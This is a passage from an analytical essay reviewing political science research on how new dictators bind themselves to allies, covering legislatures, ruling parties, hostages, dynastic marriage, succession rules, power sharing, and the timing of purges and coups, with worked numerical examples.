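The figures also describe regimes, but consolidation concerns individual rulers. Mexico's regime lasted for decades, though each of its presidents left after one term. Magaloni points out that researchers who studied individual leaders often missed the durability of party regimes. But their results may be more relevant than hers to a ruler who wants to stay in office himself.

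In the 2009 version of their paper, Boix and Svolik studied individual rulers, using data on legislatures from 1950 to 1999. Dictators without a legislature were about three times as likely to lose power through a coup or revolt, and they lasted 6.1 years on average, compared with 8.5 years for those with one. After Boix and Svolik accounted for other influences, such as national income and the type of dictatorship, having a legislature was associated with about one-eighth the risk of a coup.

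They also examined which dictators set up legislatures. Nobody can measure the balance of power inside a ruling coalition directly, so they used the variety of a country's exports as a substitute, reasoning that a ruler needs fewer allies to control a one-product economy. In a given year, a dictator without a legislature had about a one in eight chance of creating one if the country had varied exports, but only one in 28 if it exported a single product. Dependence on oil, which should have had a similar effect, made no clear difference.

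### Institutions or the power behind them

If the balance of power determines which rulers have legislatures, it may also determine which of them survive. Pepinsky (2013), in *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism*, argues that research on dictators' parties had largely ignored this possibility. Institutions may simply reflect deeper political, social or economic relations. A ruler strong enough to open a legislature can usually close it again. If he keeps it open only because his allies would otherwise overthrow him, their strength may be what protects them, and it would do so even without a legislature.

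Dictators with legislatures could face fewer coups even if legislatures had no effect on coups. Suppose, in an invented example, that 100 of 200 dictators have allies who are evenly matched and wary of fighting. Eighty of these dictators have legislatures, and 10 percent face a coup whether or not they have one. The other 100 have allies who are unevenly matched and quarrelsome. Only 20 of these have legislatures, and 40 percent face a coup, again with or without one. There would be 16 coups among the 100 dictators with legislatures and 34 among the 100 without. A researcher who couldn't observe how well matched the allies were would conclude that legislatures cut the risk by about half.

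Researchers can adjust for exports or income, but neither is a good measure of a ruler's relationship with his generals. How a ruler came to power also matters. Boix and Svolik found that those who took over in a coup or civil war tended to abolish legislatures. Such rulers have also just shown how a coup or rebellion can succeed, which may explain part of their extra risk of losing power.

A simple comparison of rulers with and without legislatures could also make legislatures look less useful than they are. Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski argue that dictators create legislatures when they face strong opponents. If so, rulers with legislatures are in more danger to begin with.

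A fairer test would look at rulers who gained a legislature or opposition parties for reasons unrelated to their own safety. The end of the Cold War is an imperfect test because it changed two things at once. Many poor African countries allowed several parties to compete in order to keep foreign aid, but the superpowers also withdrew much of their support for dictators, which weakened those rulers relative to their own allies. Boix and Svolik use the end of the Cold War as a measure of that shift in power.

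Myerson's argument gives a reason to think institutions can matter in their own right. The two notables are equally strong with or without a council, but they can rely on the ruler's promise only if they have one. Pepinsky's objection is most persuasive for rulers outside the middle range, for whom a council makes no difference. Nobody knows how many new rulers are inside that range, and the statistics can't show it.

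### Why weak institutions tend to stay weak

A ruler who needs a strong institution can't create one just by announcing it. Meng and colleagues explain this Catch-22 with a model Robert Powell published in 2021. A ruler offers an opponent a permanent share of the budget, but the arrangement takes time to put in place, and the ruler can't commit to not sabotaging it in the meantime. Suppose the opponent can expect 240 from a rebellion, while the arrangement would be worth 400 to him if it took hold and 50 if the ruler wrecked it. He should accept only if he puts the chance of sabotage below about 46 percent. If the courts and budget rules are hard for the ruler to evade, that chance might be 20 percent, and the offer would be worth 330. If the ruler can dissolve any council by decree, the chance might be 70 percent. The offer would then be worth only 155, and the opponent would rebel even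 if the ruler had meant to keep his word.

Some rules automatically penalize a ruler who breaks his promises. After the revolution of 1688, the English Parliament approved the Crown's budget for one year at a time, and the old budget did not carry over if the king failed to win approval for a new one. Parliament also controlled the money for the army. A king who tried to rule without Parliament would soon have run short of money. But Parliament secured these rules just after a revolution had replaced one king with another, when its bargaining position was unusually strong.

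A ruler may also avoid institutions because he fears that they will become too strong. In a model by Fearon and Francois, an elite gives up some power under a constitution that protects its privileges, and the threat of a coup by the elite deters the other side from breaking the agreement. After years out of office, the elite may lose its influence over the army, and the other side can then rewrite the constitution. If the elite expects this, it won't give up power.

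### Parties formed before and after a seizure of power

By Boix and Svolik's count, between 80 and 90 percent of dictatorships had at least one party from 1950 to 1990, so a ruler's allies learn very little from a party's existence. They need to know whether it could restrain him. *All Power to the Party* defines a strong party as one whose organisation controls decisions and the distribution of resources, and finds that ruling parties vary widely in strength. According to *Survival Through Strength* (2020), earlier research had "asserted rather than tested" the importance of a party's strength.

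Strong parties seem to be rare. Meng (2019), in *Ruling Parties in Authoritarian Regimes*, found that most ruling parties in dictatorships from 1946 to 2008 did not survive the death or departure of their founding leader. This is a serious problem for the theory that parties make promises believable, because the theory requires members to expect the party to last. The colonel in the earlier example has little reason to wait ten years for a post if the party is likely to collapse when its elderly ruler dies. Such a party may still help the ruler while he is alive, for example by organising his supporters.

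Meng and colleagues argue that a party's power to constrain a ruler depends on its origins. A party that existed before the takeover usually has its own leaders, members and loyalties, so it can resist him. A party that a sitting president creates is typically his personal instrument, because he chose its officials and can dismiss them, and they have no one else to rely on. *The Autocratic Ruling Parties Dataset*, which covers 1940 to 2015, shows that most ruling parties were not created by sitting dictators. It also confirms that ruling parties are associated with more stable regimes, and that their origins affect how long they last.

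Founding a party before the dictator takes power is evidently not enough to make it last. If most parties were older than their dictators' rule and most still failed to outlive their founding leader, some of the older parties must have been weak too. Where older parties do last longer, the party itself may not be the reason. A movement that organised thousands of people and fought its way to power was strong before it took office, and its leaders might have held together under another arrangement.

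Mexico's party doesn't fit the usual pattern, because Calles created it when he was already in power. But the commanders who joined it could defend themselves with their own troops and territory, and no strongman was left who could easily dominate the rest. About a quarter of the army rebelled when the party was founded, and the government defeated these rebels, who were the party's most determined opponents. A colonel who copied the party's rules without these advantages might well get a much weaker party.

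Magaloni acknowledges that her theory doesn't explain how credible parties arise. She suggests that some may first go through a period of heavy purges, as the Soviet party did under Stalin and the Chinese party under Mao. A ruler who follows that path lacks a party his allies can trust during the years when he most needs one, and he can get one later only if he survives them.

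## How have rulers bound themselves without strong institutions?

A new ruler without a party or council that his allies trust may still be able to bind himself by putting something he values at risk, or by giving up something he could use against his allies. Kings and warlords did this for centuries. Some of their methods needed only ingenuity, but others depended on relatives, territory or rivals that a ruler couldn't choose to have.

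### Why giving up a choice can help

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows this and expects him to give way. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

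The buyer commits himself in order to get more, whereas a ruler has to arrange to be worse off if he takes more. Schelling compares such a promise to a company's right to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but few people would lend to a company they couldn't sue. If a dictator's allies can't sue him, he needs another way to make his promises believable.

Outsiders can undo some substitutes for strong institutions. Schelling points out that the seller could pay the third person to cancel the bet. In June 1215 King John of England accepted Magna Carta, which allowed 25 barons to seize his castles and lands if he broke it. By the end of August the pope had declared the charter void at John's request, so the barons could take the castles only by fighting for them.

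### Hostages

Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguishes threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage, from commitments that both sides make to protect a relationship. Hostages can be used to protect a relationship. The general in the earlier example promised his two commanders 30 each, but within a year he would be able to pay them 5 each and keep the other 50. Suppose he sends them his son, whom he values at 60, and they will kill the boy if he cheats. He would then lose 60 by cheating and gain only 50, so the commanders can expect their 30, which is better than the 18 they could expect from rebelling.

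The general's son is good security because the general values him and the commanders gain nothing by harming him. A castle would be worse, because the commanders might keep it even if the general paid them in full. The survey *Commitments by Hostage Posting* notes that a hostage can also compensate the injured side, but anything valuable enough to do that also gives its holder a reason to keep it.

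The holder must also be willing to carry out the threat. In 1152 an English baron, John Marshal, gave his young son William to King Stephen as security for a truce, then broke it. According to a thirteenth-century biography of William, John said he still had the hammer and anvils to make better sons. Stephen couldn't bring himself to hang the boy.

William was held captive to secure a subject's loyalty, not to bind the king. John likewise took hostages from Englishmen as security for their loyalty, and Magna Carta required him to return them. In Japan, the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, required the regional lords to leave their wives and heirs in the capital, Edo. The shoguns relaxed the rule in 1862 and lost power about five years later, but they may have relaxed it because they were already weak.

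Taking hostages from allies can make it safer for a ruler to share power, though it doesn't make his own promises believable. In the earlier ten-year example, a ruler who made his general minister of defence would keep only 520, because the general could expect 480 from a later coup. The ruler therefore preferred to face a coup at once, which was worth 560 to him and 240 to the general. Suppose the general's son lives at court, and the ruler will kill him if his father rebels. If the general values his son at 100, a later coup is worth only 380 to him. The ruler can give him 380 and keep 620, so both men prefer the deal to a coup now.

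The deal works if the general values his son at between 40 and 240. Below 40, the ruler would still rather fight. Above 240, the general would be too afraid for his son to defend a share worth accepting.

Rulers have occasionally given hostages to powerful subordinates. In 1586 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was close to controlling all of Japan, wanted Tokugawa Ieyasu to come to Osaka and submit. Hideyoshi had failed to defeat Ieyasu, who had good reason to fear a trap. Hideyoshi sent his own mother to Ieyasu's territory as a hostage, and Ieyasu made the journey.

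This was a clever move, and most rulers have a relative they love. But Ieyasu had his own provinces and army, so he could have kept the old woman out of Hideyoshi's reach. The two commanders in the capital have nowhere as secure to hold the general's son. Once the new presidential guard is strong enough for the general to cheat the commanders, it may also be strong enough to rescue the boy.

### Dynastic marriage

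A princess who married into another ruling family could serve as a hostage, messenger or spy. In *A Network of Thrones*, Benzell and Cooke (2018) studied whether family ties kept the peace between Europe's Christian monarchies from 1495 to 1918. They studied wars between states, not coups, but the monarchs, like dictators, had no higher court to enforce their promises.

A simple comparison found no consistent link between living family ties and peace. This could be misleading, because rulers often arranged marriages with the families they most expected to fight. For example, if marriage halved the risk of war, but only pairs of rulers with twice the usual risk arranged one, pairs linked by marriage would fight as often as other pairs.

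Benzell and Cooke therefore looked at what happened when someone who linked two rulers died. If a king is married to another king's daughter, her death breaks the shortest family link between the two kings, and the next shortest may run through several distant relatives. They found 274 people whose deaths broke such links. They left out 12 whose deaths might have been political, such as a duke hit by a cannonball.

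On average, a pair of monarchies was at war in 4 percent of years. A typical death of a relative who linked the two rulers raised that risk by about 1.65 percentage points, or roughly two-fifths. The deaths of close relatives who didn't link them had no such effect, which suggests that the lost tie mattered more than grief or disruption at court. *Family ties* (American Economic Association, 2021) estimates the effect of a much larger change. If two rulers whose children had married each other lost all family connection, their yearly risk of war rose by 9.5 percentage points.

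This is fairly strong evidence that losing a family tie made war more likely. But war was already somewhat more common just before the deaths, perhaps because some of the relatives were too ill to mediate. The study also doesn't show that forming a new tie brings peace, which is what a new ruler would need to know.

It also does not show how the marriage ties worked. Catherine, a Habsburg princess married to the king of Poland, regularly sent her father reports on her husband's dealings with Muscovy. If marriages kept the peace mainly by conveying information, they addressed a lack of information and would do little for a general who already knows that the ruler will be able to cheat him next year.

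Marriage can also create new reasons to fight. The humanist Erasmus blamed royal marriages for wars over inheritance. Benzell and Cooke's figures suggest that rulers who shared a grandparent may have fought more often than unrelated ones, though the estimate is imprecise.

A colonel can arrange a marriage as easily as a king could, but the marriage won't restrain a relative who can gain enough by ignoring it. Hideyoshi's son married Ieyasu's granddaughter in 1603. Twelve years later Ieyasu besieged the young man's castle, and the young man killed himself. Kim Jong-un removed Jang Song-thaek, his own uncle by marriage.

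### A named heir

Allies may worry that the ruler will die before he can reward them. Naming an heir can reassure them that the regime will outlast him, but it also gives the heir a reason to overthrow the ruler. In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) compared the fates of 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800.

| Succession rule | Monarchs | Deposed by domestic rivals | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
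|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son (primogeniture) | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election, mostly by the elite | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Eldest brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

An heir's age helps explain the pattern. Suppose a king is 50, he and his possible heirs will all live to 65, and a coup has an even chance of success. A son of 20 can wait 15 years and then reign for 30. If he attempts a coup now, he has an even chance of reigning for 45 years, an average of 22.5, so he does better to wait. A brother of 48 would reign for only 2 years if he waited. A coup now gives him an even chance of reigning for 17 years, an average of 8.5, so he does better to attempt it.

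The son's patience depends on how sure he is of inheriting the throne. If he thinks there is more than a one in four chance that his father will disinherit him, waiting is worth less than 22.5 years, and he too should strike. Meng and colleagues mention this danger in modern dictatorships, where an heir may act first because he expects the ruler to change his mind. Primogeniture reduces the danger by making it hard for the ruler to choose another heir.

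Kings who were already secure may have found it easier to introduce primogeniture. Kokkonen and Sundell partly accounted for this by comparing each state only with itself over time, and the risk of deposition was still about two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election. But they counted a new succession law only if a successor had taken the throne under it and lasted at least a year. Their figures therefore show how well rules worked once established, not how often a ruler who announced one could make it last.

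Primogeniture also had drawbacks. *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* explains that election and succession by brothers were more likely to produce adult kings who were ready for battle. Hideyoshi's heir was five when his father died in 1598. The great lords had sworn to protect the boy, but within about two years they were at war with one another, and Ieyasu won.

A dictator in his thirties who has just seized power may have only small children and no tradition that obliges anyone to obey them. Even a suitable heir would mainly reassure his allies about what will happen after his death, and wouldn't stop him from cheating them while he was alive.

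### Sharing control of the army

A ruler can appoint someone else as minister of defence. According to Meng and colleagues, he could instead abolish the post, leave it empty or take it himself. Giving someone the post can make it dangerous for the ruler to cheat them, as with the general in the earlier example.

Almost any ruler can make such an appointment, but he can usually cancel it as well. If he dismisses a minister who has no following and has not yet placed any officers of his own, the post has given the minister no protection. The appointment binds the ruler only if the minister already has supporters in the army or has time to win some. Because of the threat-enhancing effect, the ruler has reason to choose someone who has neither.

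Rivals who keep their own forces don't depend on the ruler to appoint them. Iraqi governments have made several autonomy deals with the Kurds in the north, whose militia, the Peshmerga, gave the governments more to lose by breaking them. But when the central government was weak after the wars of 1991 and 2003, the Kurds used the government and army they already had to become effectively independent. Fearon and David Laitin assume a ruler can't share power with rebels unless the rebels keep their weapons.

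Leaving rivals armed may be wise, but the ruler doesn't create their strength. Officers in a new junta differ from the Kurds because their brigades belong to the army, so an officer who loses his post usually loses his troops too.

Some allies can punish a ruler without weapons by taking their wealth elsewhere, though a brigade commander can't do the same with his brigade. Medieval merchants could hide their money from the king, so many monarchs gave towns charters and seats in parliament in return for taxes on trade. One study found that the rule of law in China is better enforced in regions where foreign investors dominate than where Chinese investors do, probably because foreign money can leave more easily.

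### Foreign guarantors

An outside power could promise to punish a ruler who cheats his allies. The political scientist Barbara Walter has argued that such guarantees are often necessary to end civil wars. But the guarantor, like the third person in Schelling's bet, may be open to a better offer. If a foreign government would lose 20 by punishing the ruler and values a stable ally at only 10, the ruler's allies shouldn't count on its help. Schelling suggests that the best third party is one whose success depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

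Foreign governments also often protect the ruler himself. In 1964 French paratroopers restored President Léon M'ba of Gabon to power after soldiers overthrew him. A ruler who expects such a rescue is safer from his officers but has less reason to keep his promises to them.

In South Sudan, foreign mediators helped negotiate a peace agreement in 2015 between President Salva Kiir and his rival Riek Machar. Machar returned to the capital in April 2016 as vice president, with more than a thousand of his own soldiers. Fighting broke out in July, even though United Nations peacekeepers were already in the city, and Machar fled.

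### When both sides could retake the capital

Roessler and Ohls, in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States*, argue that power sharing depends less on mediators or strong institutions than on the balance of force. It holds only if both the ruling group and its rival could credibly threaten to recapture the state after being shut out. The ruler shares power because excluding a strong rival is dangerous, even though bringing the rival into government makes a coup easier. Once in government, the rival is discouraged from taking full control because the ruling group is also strong enough to fight back.

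Suppose two groups share a government worth 100 and take 50 each. If one group seizes everything, the other can fight a war that destroys 40 and that each side has an even chance of winning. The seizure is then worth 0.5 × 60 = 30, less than the 50 from sharing, so neither group attempts it. If the excluded group couldn't fight back, the seizure would be worth the full 100.

Roessler and Ohls use statistics and cases, mainly from weak states in sub-Saharan Africa. As with legislatures, such statistics can mislead if rulers share power mainly when they are already in danger. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* tries to correct for this by modelling how likely a government is to share power at each level of threat.

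The theory fits ethnic or regional groups better than officers. Meng and colleagues, summarising Roessler and Ohls, say that a group is best placed to revolt if it is large and lives near the capital. A ruler can't choose a group's size or location. A general without a regional or ethnic following may be unable to regain power once dismissed.

Judgment still matters, because a ruler can misread the balance of power. He may choose a weak partner who seems harmless but is too weak to trust him. He may also exclude a strong rival who would have accepted half. But that deal would still have depended on the rival's strength, which the ruler did not create.

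### Building trust in small steps

One of Schelling's methods depends less on the ruler's circumstances. For example, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, but neither wants to pay first. If they divide the money into many small payments and take turns, neither risks more than one payment at a time.

A ruler and a general who each have ten companies of soldiers in the capital could send them away in the same manner. Suppose they split an income of 100 evenly, a fight would destroy 20, and each man's chance of winning equals his share of the companies. If the ruler sent away all ten at once, the general could take everything. If he sends away one, the general has 10 of the remaining 19 companies. Fighting would then get the general about 42 on average, less than the 50 he gets from the even split, so he sends one away in turn.

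They can safely continue until each has two companies left. When one man goes from three to two, the other still has three and can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 from a fight, which is not enough to make him attack. If one of them then went down to one company, the other could expect two-thirds of 80, or about 53, and would attack. A skilful ruler would therefore stop at two. Neither man would then have to trust the other with much, although anyone else with a few companies nearby would be a danger to both.

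The method works only if each man can see what the other has done. Schelling suggests basing agreements on things people can observe, even if those are not exactly what they care about. The general can't observe whether the ruler intends to betray him, but he can count soldiers in barracks. If the ruler has a secret guard, or can bring his companies back overnight, the general has little reason to send his own away.

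The ruler and the general also start out equally strong. If the ruler already had ten companies and the general only two, fighting would be worth about 67 to the ruler, and he would have no reason to accept an even split. If two evenly matched men hadn't thought of the steps, a good adviser could design them and so make believable a promise that neither would otherwise have trusted.

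## Do purges and coups look more like misjudgment or distrust?

If new rulers often overlook safer ways to treat their allies, the record of purges and coups should contain many badly timed moves. A ruler who misreads his generals' strength will sometimes dismiss them while they can still fight back. If he survives his first mistakes, he should learn from them. A ruler who judges well but can't make a believable promise should instead wait until his allies are briefly too weak to resist, and purge them only then.

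| | If misjudgment is the main cause | If distrust is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of purges | Poorly matched to the allies' strength | When the allies temporarily can't resist |
| What follows a purge | Often a coup | Seldom an immediate coup |
| Effect of experience | Later purges backfire less often | No improvement unless the allies grow weaker |
| Timing of coups | After avoidable provocations | When the allies expect to lose power |

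### Why allies sometimes put up with a purge

Some purges are badly timed. President Milton Obote of Uganda tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, and Amin overthrew him in 1971. In 1999 Pakistan's elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who was abroad. Musharraf's supporters arrested Sharif within 17 hours. Other rulers purge openly and stay in power. Saddam Hussein typically announced the names of suspected officers in front of their colleagues. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) tries to explain when a ruler can purge without being overthrown.

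In Sudduth's model, a purge weakens the allies only after a delay, because dismissed officers keep their followers for a while. The allies see the purge and can attempt a coup at once or wait. Suppose a successful coup is worth 80 to them. Their chance of success is 20 percent this year, so a coup now is worth 16. If the ruler left them alone, their chance would recover to 50 percent next year. He can purge them enough to keep next year's chance at 20 percent, and they still gain nothing by acting now instead of waiting. Next year he will have to pay them only 16 instead of 40, so he purges them if doing so costs him less than 24.

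With p₁ as the allies' chance this year and p₂ as their chance next year without a purge, a purge of size c cuts next year's chance to p₂/(1 + c). The largest purge they will tolerate is

c = p₂/p₁ − 1,

which is 1.5 in the example. If they are already as strong as they will ever be, they tolerate no purge at all, and a sensible ruler doesn't attempt one.

Nobody in this model misjudges anything. The ruler would save the cost of the purge if he could believe a promise from his allies to keep accepting 16 after they recover, but he knows they would then demand 40.

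### Purges after a successful coup

Sudduth argues that allies are especially weak just after a coup puts a new ruler in office. The coup has shown that enough armed men support him, so an officer who wants him gone expects little help from the others. This evidence soon goes out of date, and the officers regain their ability to act together.

Support from other people seems to matter a great deal to whether a coup succeeds. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, used data on coups from 1950 to 2021. None of the 198 attempts they class as narrow conspiracies succeeded, compared with 71 of the 82 with broad support. The contrast probably exaggerates the effect of support, since people also rush to support a coup that is winning.

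To test the argument, Sudduth searched news reports and country histories for purges of military officers and security chiefs under 438 leaders in 111 countries between 1969 and 2003. A dismissal counted if the officer was a popular rival, opposed the ruler's policies or had come under suspicion of plotting. Dismissals for incompetence did not count, nor did the punishment of officers who had fought against the ruler during his coup. Rulers carried out purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or one year in ten. The article grew out of the same author's dissertation, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (Koga 2013), which covers 438 dictators in 110 countries.

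In a ruler's first year, the odds that he would purge officers were about three times as high if he had come to power in a coup. The gap narrowed with time and was no longer statistically clear after about six years. When Sudduth left out purges of people linked to the previous government, the odds were still about 2.4 times as high, so those purges do not fully explain the difference.

Rulers who had come to power in a coup also had only about a third of other rulers' odds of falling to a coup in their first year. This advantage was clear for about three years. Other rulers were in the most danger at the start of their rule, when they purged least.

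The distrust explanation predicts this timing. Careless rulers would be unlikely to produce it, because they would have no reason to hold back just when their allies were most dangerous. But the results complicate the idea that allies strike early because they are losing power. Officers who have just helped a man into office may already fear him but be unable to find enough others to help remove him.

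The early purges might also have caused the low risk of a coup, rather than resulted from it. The difference between the two kinds of ruler remains when Sudduth accounts for purges, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

Sudduth's figures also give a rough idea of how often purges backfire. The odds of a successful coup were about 1.5 times as high in years with a purge as in years without one, but the data are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds to nearly three times the odds. Even a precise estimate would describe only the purges that rulers chose to carry out. It would not show what would have happened to the rulers who held back if they had purged.

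Sudduth also estimated each ruler's coup risk in each year and compared it with the usual risk in his country. When the risk was one percentage point lower than usual, the odds of a purge were roughly 8 to 11 percent higher. This test adds less evidence than it seems to, because the estimated risk depends partly on how the ruler took power and how long he had held it, which the first test already used.

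Allies may also tolerate a purge for reasons that have little to do with its timing. According to *Autocratic Personalization as Elite Free Riding*, they leave the risk of resisting to one another and sometimes gain promotions or money when a colleague falls. An unopposed purge therefore doesn't prove that the ruler chose his moment well.

### What the average ruler hides

Rulers could time their purges well on average even if bad timing caused most of their falls. Suppose 100 rulers each carry out one purge. Fifty are skilled and purge only when their allies are weak. The other fifty purge at random times, so half of their purges hit strong allies. Weak allies overthrow the ruler after 4 percent of the purges against them, and strong allies after 40 percent. Then 75 of the 100 purges hit weak allies, but 10 of the 13 expected falls follow purges of strong allies.

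| | Purges | Rulers who fall |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled rulers, weak allies | 50 | 2 |
| Unskilled rulers, weak allies | 25 | 1 |
| Unskilled rulers, strong allies | 25 | 10 |

Three-quarters of the purges hit weak allies, so a statistical study would find that rulers tend to purge at safe moments. Yet ten of the 13 rulers who fell had purged at a bad moment. Sudduth's results are therefore better evidence about why rulers purge than about why they fall. Estimating how many falls were preventable would require studying the rulers who fell.

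The effect of experience is hard to test for a similar reason. If the survivors in this example purge a second and a third time in the same way, the share of purges that bring down the ruler drops from 13 percent to 12 and then to 11. This happens even though no ruler has learned anything, because the unskilled rulers fall faster and a larger share of those who remain are skilled. Each purge would also weaken a real ruler's allies, which would make his later purges safer even if his judgment never improved.

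Sudduth found that each earlier purge was associated with about 10 percent higher odds of another in a given year. This is weak evidence that rulers who purge tend to keep purging, but it doesn't show whether they get better at it.

### What rulers do after a failed coup

A ruler who survives a coup attempt learns who was willing to move against him, and his remaining enemies have fewer potential allies. The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* gives detailed results on how much power dictators gather after such attempts. The researchers scored each dictatorship from 0 to 1 on eight indicators, such as whether the ruler personally controls the security apparatus, promotes officers for their loyalty and chooses the ruling party's executive committee. The average score was 0.48.

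In one comparison, the predicted score rose from 0.43 before a failed coup to 0.52 after, or about a third of a standard deviation. In yearly data from two years before a failed coup to two years after, the estimated rise was between 0.07 and 0.12. Over longer periods, it was about 0.05 once the researchers accounted for other influences, and mostly not statistically significant.

The biggest changes were in the army. Rulers became more likely to promote officers for loyalty, and the estimated chance of military purges rose by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the list of coups used. The researchers found no clear change in the ruler's control over the party's executive committee.

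A ruler might take more power after any attack, either out of fear or with the attack as an excuse. The researchers therefore looked at failed assassination attempts, which usually involve fewer people and often fail by luck, so the ruler learns less from them about who in the regime is disloyal. The score fell at first after these attempts and then rose slowly. It also dipped slightly after a civil war began. This suggests that rulers gather power after a failed coup not only because it scares them but also because it gives them an opportunity.

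But a skilled ruler and an unskilled one could easily look the same here. A failed coup exposes the plotters, so even a ruler who judges people poorly knows whom to arrest. The two rulers would differ in whether they also removed loyal officers, which the score doesn't measure. The comparison also leaves out rulers who handled the danger so badly that the coup succeeded.

The evidence on what happens before a coup gives less support to the distrust explanation. If allies strike because the ruler is taking power from them, one might expect the score to rise before an attempt. The researchers found no clear rise in the one to three years before. But allies may act on what they expect the ruler to do, and a yearly score can miss a sudden threat. In Algeria, Houari Boumédiène dismissed or reassigned five members of the ruling council on 10 December 1967. Colonel Tahar Zbiri, whose faction was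 losing influence, attempted a coup four days later.

Boumédiène's air force and gendarmes stayed loyal, and the coup failed. He then abolished the army's general staff, which Zbiri had led. His purge had provoked the coup, but he came out of it stronger. If a few more units had joined Zbiri, the same purge would look like a blunder.

### Exchanging coups for civil wars

Purges can also look like blunders because of the wars that follow them. In *The Enemy Within*, Roessler (2011) asked why African rulers exclude ethnic groups from government despite the risk of civil war. He combined data on which groups held power with his own records of the ethnicity of people who plotted coups and rebellions in sub-Saharan Africa. He found that exclusion raises the risk of civil war but lowers the risk of a coup.

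Rulers were significantly more likely to exclude the friends and allies who had helped them take power than to exclude other groups in the government. In the first three years after a purge, these co-conspirators and members of their ethnic group were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they were at the top of the regime.

A ruler can knowingly accept a higher risk of rebellion to reduce the risk of a coup. Suppose that if he keeps his partner in government, there is a 12 percent chance of a coup attempt each year, and half of all attempts succeed. There is also a 1 percent chance of a rebellion, and one rebellion in ten succeeds. His chance of losing power that year is about 6.1 percent. If he excludes his partner, the chance of a coup attempt falls to 4 percent, but the chance of a rebellion rises to 16 percent. His chance of losing power falls to about 3.6 percent, even though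 his country is far more likely to have a war.

Men who hold ministries and command troops have little reason to start a rebellion in the countryside, because a coup is quicker. Their rate of rebellion is therefore low to begin with, and part of the sixteenfold increase comes from a switch from coups to rebellion rather than a new wish to fight.

Roessler attributes exclusion to a commitment problem between factions that each control some of the state's forces. According to a book note from PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, his later work adds that these factions build personal networks inside the security services for protection, which gives everyone else a further reason to be afraid.

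The choice of targets fits the distrust account, since former co-conspirators have already shown they can overthrow a government. But a ruler who wrongly suspected a loyal friend would also leave a record of exclusion followed by rebellion. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know whether the friend was dangerous before the ruler drove him out.

Roessler thinks rulers purge in response to a rising threat from inside the regime, while Sudduth thinks they purge when the immediate threat is low. Both could be partly right, since a ruler who fears what his partner could do in three years may purge him now, while the partner is weak. Sudduth's evidence on timing is more direct, but it covers purges of officers and may not apply to purges of ethnic groups, which can fight back from outside the army.

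Rulers who guard against coups may also misjudge how much they raise the risk of civil war. In *Trading coups for civil war*, Jonathan Powell (2014), not the Robert Powell of the bargaining models, argues that African leaders have built up the forces that protect them from coups and given less attention to the regular army, which has to fight rebels. A ruler might ruin his army because he wrongly expects any rebellion to be weak, or because he knows the danger and still fears his generals more, so a ruined army alone is not enough to distinguish misjudgment from distrust.

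### Whether rival armed units work

A ruler can try to protect himself from the army by creating a presidential guard or militarised police outside its command. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. If it works, it is evidence that a ruler's tactics can affect whether he survives, even when his allies distrust him.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined data on state security forces in many countries with sixteen case studies. She found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the army with rival units, mainly because some soldiers then have an incentive to resist the coup, and less because several forces are hard to coordinate. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* notes that twelve of the sixteen coups failed, and that the army's strength was only weakly related to counterbalancing or to the success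 of coups. This makes it less likely that rulers with rival units were safer only because their armies were weak.

But rival units don't reduce the number of coup attempts. In Hamilton College's interview *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin says they can even provoke coups by causing resentment in the armed forces, and that they make an attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. Her book finds more coup attempts when rulers create new units.

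In an invented example, a ruler without a guard has a 10 percent chance of facing a coup attempt each year, and half of all attempts succeed, so his yearly risk of losing power is 5 percent. With an established guard, the chance of an attempt is the same but only three in ten succeed, which lowers his risk to 3 percent. In the year he creates the guard, the chance of an attempt doubles to 20 percent, and half of attempts still succeed because the guard isn't ready to fight, so his risk is 10 percent. He then needs two and a half years at the lower risk to make up for the extra risk of that first year.

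A good adviser could help the ruler decide whether and when to accept that danger, but couldn't make the officers welcome a force that will later let him ignore them. De Bruin attributes the extra attempts to anger, while the commitment explanation is that officers strike before the guard is ready. Attempts would cluster around the guard's creation either way, so their timing can't show which explanation is right.

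Other researchers are less convinced that these measures protect rulers. A coup researcher who reviewed De Bruin's book for PRIO writes that his own earlier work left him unimpressed by counterbalancing. Baker and his co-authors estimate that governments with more coup-proofing, a broader term for measures meant to prevent coups, were weaker during coup attempts. In their simulation, raising coup-proofing by one standard deviation increased successful coups from 173 to about 200 and reduced failed ones from 225 to about 198.

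Baker and colleagues suggest that the risk of a coup causes this, since governments that expect one have the most reason to prepare. Their model also assumes that coup-proofing doesn't affect whether anyone attempts a coup, so it can't test De Bruin's finding that new units provoke attempts. Her case studies help because they trace what soldiers did during a coup, including whether they resisted.

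Even if rival units protect rulers, a ruler who fell without one may have known that his officers would strike as soon as he began recruiting. His record would look the same as that of a ruler who never thought of creating one.

### Purges and plots that leave no record

A purge that a ruler is too afraid to attempt doesn't appear in any data set. Suppose 40 rulers have allies who would overthrow them for attempting a purge. Thirty-five recognize the danger and do nothing, while five attempt a purge and fall. Seven out of eight rulers judged the danger correctly, but a researcher who looked only at purges would see five failures in five attempts and might conclude that such rulers have terrible judgment.

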